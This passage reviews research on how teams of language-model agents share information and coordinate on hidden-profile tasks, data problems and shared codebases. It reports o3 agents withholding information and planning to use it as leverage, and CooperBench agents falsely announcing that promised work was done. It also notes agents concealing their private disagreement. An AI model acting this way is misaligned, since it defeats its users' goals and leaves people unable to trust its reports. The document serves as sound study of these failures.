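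Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Each candidate had four bad points, but candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In one condition, each student read only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad ones. Together, the members of each group had every fact about every candidate, but groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured at the start.

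Stasser and Titus offered two explanations. One is that a fact known to everybody has more chances to come up. If each of *n* members mentions any given fact with probability *p*, the group hears a shared fact with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

but hears a fact that only one member knows with probability *p*. For four members and a *p* of 30%, that is 76% against 30%. The other explanation is that people recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile the shared facts have led them to prefer the wrong one.

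Later experiments with people support this account. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups discussed facts everyone knew much more than facts only one member knew, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had full information. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups also talked more about what they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

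### Groups compared with one informed agent

Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models on HiddenBench. After discussion, agents with divided facts chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Random guessing in a task with three options would be right 33% of the time. Discussion still helped, since agents were right only 8–22% of the time beforehand.

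People did somewhat better as groups and somewhat worse as individuals. The next table compares them with GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Li, Naito and Shirado then changed GPT-4.1's instructions and the make-up of the group, again on three tasks.

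| Change | Agents right after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Agents reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Agents know that their facts may differ | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| An extra agent summarizes the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts before discussion | 96.7% |

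Forcing the agents to disclose their facts almost solved the problem. They did better than single agents with the same facts (73.3%), so discussion may have helped once all the facts were shared. The summaries could only contain what an agent had already said.

Telling agents to share everything worked only half as well as making them do it. One likely reason is that the standard prompt also asked for replies of one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task has eight facts, and if it has room for only two or three, it will probably choose those that seem most relevant. The benchmark may therefore overstate how badly agents would do if they had room to list every fact.

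The benefit of a dissenting agent fits Stasser and Titus's prediction that early disagreement among people would draw out more of the facts. Two dissenters (34.2%) helped less than one, and three (24.2%) hardly helped at all.

More discussion did not reliably help. GPT-4.1's score rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty, although the last change could be chance. Larger groups did worse, with 51% of agents right in groups of three, 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. Some decline is expected, because the instructions for generating these tasks require every hidden fact to be necessary. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts are mentioned 51% of the time in a group of three and 21% of the time in a group of seven. The actual fall was much steeper, but the result for seven agents comes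 from only five tasks.

### Unspoken facts and ignored facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option. Each model played 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if most of its votes went to the right option.

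Single agents with all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models succeeded 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With 400 episodes per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too large to be explained by chance.

Anthropic concludes that performance improves with a model's intelligence, whereas Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither model size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted group performance. These findings are compatible, because nearly all of Anthropic's models solved the tasks alone but only one, Mythos 5, did well in groups, so ability on the task was not enough. Whatever Mythos 5 does differently, its result shows that identical agents can usually solve a hidden profile without being forced to disclose their facts.

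A group can fail because an agent never mentions its fact, or because the agent mentions it after the others have settled on an answer and they give it too little weight. Anthropic notes that research on people has found both patterns, but the success rates it reports for the models don't show how often each one occurred.

HiddenBench provides good evidence of the first failure. In the transcripts, weaker models often agreed on East Town before anyone had mentioned any of the hidden facts. Stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. Li, Naito and Shirado go further and argue that the agents' trouble is in bringing facts out, not in reasoning about them, since they did so well after full disclosure. But in that condition the agents had the facts before any of them had stated a preference, so the result doesn't show that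 they would have given the same facts proper weight if they had heard them in the tenth round, when three other agents already favoured East Town.

Some evidence suggests that facts raised late in a discussion do get too little weight. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which a language model facilitator got people to share more information but did not improve their decisions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) recorded what language-model agents said publicly and answered privately in each round, and found that discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves. An agent that still says "East Town" after privately changing its mind makes the group appear to agree more than it does.

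The consensus may also be very weak evidence, because all four leaders favour East Town based on the same seven shared facts. A single new fact about the tunnel should be able to outweigh their agreement.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents in a hidden profile may stay silent because they don't realize that their fact matters. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this possible cause of silence. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, out of 100 pieces spread across the group. A public directory showed who had each piece. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole group.

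The best policy is to request everything you need, send whatever others ask for and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks, the weaker o3-mini 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If software makes all the requests, the agents' main job is to answer them, so a low score suggests they are withholding information. If software answers all the requests, a low score means the agents are bad at asking for pieces or submitting tasks. Scores are percentages of the program's total.

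| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The first three models could do the work but didn't supply one another with information. GPT-4.1 mini was bad at the work itself. The table makes o3-mini look less cooperative than it was when nothing was automated. In that condition, it answered 95% of the requests it received and completed far more tasks than it did with automated requests. Something about the automated requests, perhaps their number, seems to have made it share less.

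The evidence on o3 is more consistent. Of the private thoughts it wrote before acting, 39% contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, including one that described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such thoughts. These thoughts may not have caused o3's actions, but they match its behaviour, and the rules did not reward bargaining.

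Two small changes helped. Stating the best policy in the prompt raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5 mini's. Giving the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's total. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing.

### Collecting the parts and combining them

Even agents that share information willingly have to combine it. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number in a long list, each agent can work on its own part and send one result to a collector. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, every agent may need data from every other. A run counts as fully successful only if all the agents submit the right answer.

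Averaged over all problems and group sizes, 36.9% of agents using DeepSeek-V3.1 submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents often organized themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, for example, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. On the hardest problems, however, relying on one agent made results worse because that agent had to process everyone's data.

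Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine the information they gather. Part of their evidence is that, on the easiest problems, DeepSeek scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for exact answers. Partial correctness on these problems measures how many agents came close to the right answer, so a high score doesn't show that the agents had all the data.

In their own analysis of about 300 runs, however, agents failed to gather the data at least as often as they failed to combine it. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough others. One agent in a group of 100 submitted after contacting only 28 of them, and gave 208 instead of the correct answer, 114. In 30% of runs the agents ended with different answers, and in 29% an agent received all the data but miscalculated. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

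Larger groups also did worse partly because their problems contained more data. On the easiest problems, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent given all the data solved 97% of those sized for two agents and 20% of those sized for 100. Teams of those sizes solved 82% and 10%. On the hardest problems, teams of 50 or more solved none, while a single agent solved 27% of those sized for 50.

Agents could broadcast messages to everyone, write to chosen individuals, or leave files in a shared folder. The best method depended on the model.

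| Agents right | Broadcast | Direct messages | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

DeepSeek did about equally well with broadcasts and direct messages, while the other two did better with direct messages. An agent that broadcasts doesn't have to decide which agents need the information, but every reader gets more text to sort through, and weaker models may handle that less well.

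### Believing what the neighbours say

An agent that depends on others for its facts also has to decide when to believe them. In the *AgentsNet* transcripts, agents generally accept what their neighbours tell them. In one run, four copies of o4-mini had to choose coordinators so that every link in their network had a coordinator at one or both ends. All four agents were linked to one another, and three had worked this out and agreed to appoint three coordinators. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, said that the network was a star with himself at the centre, so he alone should be the coordinator.

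Two of the others believed him, although his claim contradicted their earlier messages. The third, Danielle, rejected it because two agents had independently described the network differently. By then it was too late to agree on anything else. Jeremy ended up as the only coordinator, which left the links among the other three uncovered.

A true message can also go out of date. In another run, the agents had to form pairs. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kyle and Dorothy, each told the other early on that it was pairing with someone else. Both arrangements fell through, but neither wrote to the other again, and both finished without a partner.

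These individual examples don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Anthropic measured a related weakness by giving an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. When the liar lied more often, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing a route fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

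Anthropic points out that just making agents more sceptical would help them with liars but hurt them in a hidden profile, where they need to believe the one colleague who has the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the trade-off isn't fixed. An agent can check a claim against other reports, which lets it reject lies and still accept a true claim that is unfamiliar.

### Repeating a belief until everyone shares it

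A simulated search from May 2026 shows what can happen when agents exchange beliefs and treat every message as new evidence, though its agents are not language models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (not the paper of the same title on small models and MMLU), Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues programmed four searchers to look for a target on a grid of 2,500 squares. Each searcher gives every square a probability of containing the target, updates it from what it sees nearby, and moves towards the most likely square. A search succeeds if enough searchers reach the target within 200 steps.

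The table compares four rules for sending messages. The last two columns are for searches in which two searchers had to arrive. The last column shows how often the searchers in a failed search ended up with nearly identical beliefs, which the paper calls malignant epistemic herding.

| What searchers send | Success, two must arrive | Success, all four must arrive | Messages per search | Herding in failed searches |
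|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 1.6% | 0 | – |
| Their likeliest square, at every step | 38.8% | 38.5% | 1,856 | 96.3% |
| Their five likeliest squares with probabilities, at every step | 63.9% | 61.1% | 1,537 | 99.0% |
| The same five squares, only after their uncertainty changes | 73.4% | 69.8% | 19 | 6.2% |

The paper reports that all three forms of communication improved success over silence, but its figures show one exception. When only two searchers had to arrive, those that sent just their likeliest square did slightly worse than those that sent nothing.

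Silent searchers are at a much greater disadvantage when all four must reach the target than when only two must. If each has a 34% chance of finding it independently, at least two will find it 42% of the time, but all four will do so only 1.3% of the time. One message from a searcher that has found the target can lead the others to it.

Constant messages cause herding through a feedback loop. Searchers give more weight to messages from confident senders. If one becomes confident about the wrong square, its message makes the others more confident in that square too. They then send the same belief back as if it were new evidence. This loop can turn one mistaken hunch into near certainty, unlike a cascade, in which each agent answers only once.

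The last rule in the table, called gating, limits this repetition. A searcher measures its uncertainty as the entropy of its belief,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each square. It sends a message only if *H* has changed by at least 0.20 since its last one. For a searcher that thinks all 2,500 squares equally likely, *H* is log 2,500, or about 7.8. To lower it by 0.20, the searcher would have to rule out about 18% of the squares. It sees roughly five new squares per step, so that would take about 90 steps. If it sees the target, *H* falls sharply and it sends a message at once.

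Gating doesn't check where a change in belief came from. A searcher that becomes more certain only because of a neighbour's message may still pass that certainty on, which could explain why some herding remains. The equivalent rule for language-model agents would be to write only when they have something new to report. This simulation can't show how well they would follow it, since they would have to judge for themselves what is new.

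### What a useful message contains

In the evacuation task, an agent that writes "My briefing says that a fire is blocking the supply truck" gives the others a fact to combine with their own, even if it doesn't see why the fact matters. If it writes "I agree that East Town looks best", the others learn nothing they could not have worked out from the shared facts. The most useful first message therefore states the fact and its source, and leaves the sender's preference for later.

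Sending facts first should help because an agent's preference affects which facts it mentions afterward. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes this bias in people, who are more likely to share information that supports the option they already prefer. Full disclosure in HiddenBench is the nearest test with language models, but it changed both how much the agents shared and when they shared it. An experiment that kept the facts the same and varied only whether agents stated their preferences before or after them would show how much the order matters.

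Naming the source lets readers check a claim and avoid counting it twice. If Jeremy had written "I have links to Douglas, Stephen and Danielle", he would have reported only what he knew, without his wrong guesses about the others. If two agents pass on the same river reading, a reader who knows it comes from one gauge can treat it as one piece of evidence. It also helps to say when a fact was true, as the case of Kyle and Dorothy shows, and how much of the data a result covers. An agent that reads "largest number in parts 1 to 28 of 100" can tell it's too early to submit.

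Labels that emphasize how many agents know a fact can mislead. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* found that a language model gave more weight to facts tagged as known to more members of the group. In a hidden profile, the widely known facts point to the wrong answer, so a label such as "known to one of four agents" may lead readers to dismiss the fact they most need. A label that gives the source, such as "from the river gauge at noon", helps readers judge the fact.

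## Observations of agent teams on long software tasks

Building software together involves all the kinds of coordination that the earlier experiments studied separately, and an early misunderstanding may go unnoticed until someone combines the code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether a message channel helps two agents work together on software.

### Two agents and one codebase

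CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two copies of a model start from the same code, and each must add a different feature. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict. Each agent edits its own copy of the code and can't see the other's. The agents can send each other free-text messages at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

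Git, the standard tool for combining code, reports a conflict when both agents have changed the same lines. Khatua and colleagues therefore tried up to three merging steps in order: using Git alone, keeping both versions of the conflicting lines, and using a small model to resolve the conflict. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded with Git alone and after all three steps.

| Model | Git alone, no messages | Git alone, messages | All steps, no messages | All steps, messages |
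|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

When Git alone merged the work of GPT-5 pairs, exchanging messages raised their success rate by 6.5 points, but it made no difference to their final success rate. Keeping both versions of disputed lines added 12.8 points for GPT-5 pairs that couldn't exchange messages and 6.2 points for those that could, so a mechanical merging rule achieved much of what the messages had. None of the final differences between pairs with and without messages is statistically significant.

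A single agent that wrote both features did much better than a team, succeeding on 48% of the tasks with GPT-5 and 47% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exchanging messages did not narrow this gap.

Larger teams did worse still. In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent's part had an independent 83% chance of working, which fits the result for two agents, teams of three would succeed 57% of the time and teams of four 47%. Success fell more steeply than that, perhaps because a team of four has six pairs of agents that can clash, while a team of two has only one.

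### Where to edit and what to write

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and progress updates. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Early planning was associated with significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels, which makes it less likely that easier tasks explain both the early plans and the clean merges. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times, compared with 22.5).

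The agents' messages were mostly about where to edit. This partly reflects their prompt, which included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and to give exact file paths and line numbers, but not to check that they understood shared functions the same way.

One pair of agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups in Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. The first agent was adding an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mainly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off by default to match an existing function. To avoid a conflict, the second agent wrote both options into its own copy, but it reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither noticed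 the contradiction, and the task failed. The second agent already had the reason for the default, so sharing more reasons might not have helped.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered question.

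Agents sometimes confidently reported success when they had broken a promise. One agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later announced, with a check mark, that both were there, but the merged code contained only one. In another run, the agents agreed that the program should correct an image's orientation before cropping it, and both expected a clean merge. The code merged without conflicts, but the merged function cropped the image without correcting its orientation.

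An agent can't check its partner's reports while the partner works in a separate copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents include in their messages the exact line that defines a function. The partner could then build on that line and compare it with the final code.

### Knowing what the partner has to build

The agents in CooperBench knew only their own features at the start. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested how much this lack of knowledge matters in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). They separated several things that a message channel usually combines: knowing that a partner exists, being able to write to it, and knowing its task. In the contradictory tasks, both agents must change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. In the complementary tasks, the two parts need a common interface,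 such as a format for the data that one part passes to the other.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, on 85 tasks in total. Cost is for the contradictory tasks, relative to a single agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
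| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, free messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, messages at checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Two at once, messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. The best version of the message channel, which gave each agent an inbox, reached 32% on contradictory tasks, significantly better than 16% but still about half the single agent's rate. Three open-weight models also gained slightly from messages, from 19% for agents that only knew of each other to between 24% and 28%.

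Showing each agent its partner's request had a much larger effect, although the agents could have asked each other for it through the channel. The agents in this condition were also told to solve both problems together, so the improvement may have come partly from the changed goal.

Even agents that agreed on a correct joint design often failed to produce it. Differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order caused merge conflicts, or each agent left the merging to the other. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that agents often try to keep their commitments but fail. The published examples from CooperBench mostly show the merged code and not what each agent wrote, so some of the broken promises there may have had similar causes.

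Working in sequence recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could read the finished code, but it would be impractical for a hundred agents because the last would have to wait for 99 others. Unexpectedly, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work more often when it could see the history of edits, in 30% of hand-offs compared with 15% without the history. The transcripts suggest that agents interpreted edits under another agent's name as failed attempts at their own task, whereas without the history they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

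### When a message carries a new fact

Messages can prevent failures when they are accurate and arrive before the recipient writes its code. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), a script changed a function in Django, a widely used web framework, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. The script might rename the function or add a required input. Each piece of code worked alone, but the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short message describing the change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

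The conditions were ideal because software wrote the message from a complete description of a finished change. Agents in the middle of a job may have only a plan to report, and the plan may change. The message also contained no argument, and the recipient didn't need one to accept that the function had a new name.

Xia and colleagues also show why such failure rates are a poor guide to everyday programming. They took 417 pairs of real changes to Django and had models write each change separately. Just one of 834 runs produced a failure that appeared only when the changes were combined. The human versions had already been through review, which may have removed any clashes, so tests on reviewed changes probably understate how often clashes arise. Tests with deliberate overlaps still show how agents handle a clash.

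### Forty-five agents with a forum

Agents depend on one another much less when they search for separate flaws. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the code.

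| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The group with the forum found 266 flaws, more than twelve times as many as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws lay outside them. Counting only flaws inside those directories, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

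The forum group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so searching in different ways was useful in itself.

Agents in the forum group built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Reading about one another's work may have helped them do so, but they could also choose where to look, which the independent agents could not. A fairer control would give 45 agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens, but no forum. The choice of model also made a large difference. A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents with the same kind of forum found 41 flaws.

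### Building a game together

Anthropic then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a task in which they did depend on one another's work. Each group had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a speed that didn't suit people. Giving the agents set roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

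The models differed in how they combined their work. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that ended up in the main version. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files to which the agent contributed most. For example, an agent that wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is low because it worked mainly on a file of its own.

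| Model | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem by keeping to their own files. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it is unclear whether the parts work well together. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still merged most of their changes.

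Every group had a forum, so the forum alone can't explain these differences. Anthropic did not report results for groups without one, so we also can't tell how much it helped any one model. A high merge rate doesn't guarantee quality either, as the games showed.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". A rule that put each agent's number in the name, similar to the seat rule at the dining table, would have made the branch names different.

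Agents that could talk to one another did not reliably choose different projects. Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together while each built something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another or divided up the ideas. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

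Agents without a channel for coordinating could do even worse. When several had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they wrote programs that retried up to 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

These are striking cases that Anthropic picked out, so they don't show how often agents behave alike. The agents also ran on the same model with nearly the same instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models.

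### How team structure affects errors

Kim and colleagues compared four team structures with a single agent in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralized team debate with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its members can also talk to one another.

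The paper has two measures of error amplification, which give very different numbers. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text of each run. The next table gives average results across six benchmarks. The task-level figures follow from the average success rates and are slightly lower than the range of about 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues report.

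| Structure | Success | Task-level | Trace-level | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |

A team of independent agents can fail at most 1.87 times as often as the single agent, which already fails on 53.4% of tasks, so 17.2 is not a ratio of task failure rates. The trace-level measure also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the teams' other features.

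Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Teams that used a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralized teams also lost track of earlier information less often, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. But teams had failures that a single agent can't have, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized ones and 12.4% in hybrids, which had the most complicated arrangements.

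The gains depended heavily on the task. Centralized teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where members could research different questions in parallel. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents on a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

Single agents fixed 52.2% of a set of real software bugs, the three kinds of team that communicated fixed 49.4% to 51.1%, and independent agents fixed 44.4%. Each combination of model and structure was tested on only 20 bugs, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so the differences between the communicating teams and the single agents could easily be due to chance.

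With the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent could spend about 670 tokens on each turn and a hybrid team only about 110. A team may therefore do worse than a single agent because its members have few tokens for reasoning, rather than because they mislead one another.

### Sorting failures by type

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Its taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 types of failure into three categories: faults in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Human annotators applied it consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

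Few of the failures seemed to be simply a lack of communication. Withholding information accounted for 0.85% of them, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action were much more common, at 13.2%, and in those cases another agent using the reasoning to predict the action would have been wrong.

The low figure for withholding may miss cases, because a reader can spot withheld information only if the transcript shows that one agent had it and another needed it. The types of failure found also depend on the systems studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents studied for MAST shared a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that keep separate private records can fail in ways that MAST doesn't include, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

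Cemri and colleagues also raised the success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points in two tests by changing how the agents worked together. This is stronger evidence about what causes failures than the labels, because a label describes what went wrong but doesn't show that the run would have succeeded without that error.

### Isolating the effect of reasons

Long software tasks reveal problems that a multiple-choice question can't, such as a promise that an agent breaks an hour later or a message about code that has since changed. They are much less informative about shared reasoning, because its effects are hard to isolate. The agents in CooperBench sent plans, questions, updates and occasional reasons through one channel, and the control removed all of them together. Anthropic's forum also carried findings and reviews. Changing a team's structure, as Kim and colleagues did, changes who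 assigns and checks the work and how many turns each agent gets, as well as who reads what.

Comparing successful runs with failed ones doesn't show whether messages help, because messages are partly a result of how the work is going. In CooperBench, pairs of agents with merge conflicts asked more questions relative to the plans they made. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble, and an agent that stopped asking them would probably do no better.

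An experimenter could isolate the effect of shared reasons by saving a run when a message arrives and continuing it several times from that point. One continuation would include the whole message, with its plan and reasons, another only the plan, and a third the plan with unrelated text of the same length as the reasons. The code and history would be identical up to that point, so a consistent difference in the merged result would show what the reasons contributed. Each version would need many repeats, since two continuations of a long task can differ by chance even after the same message.
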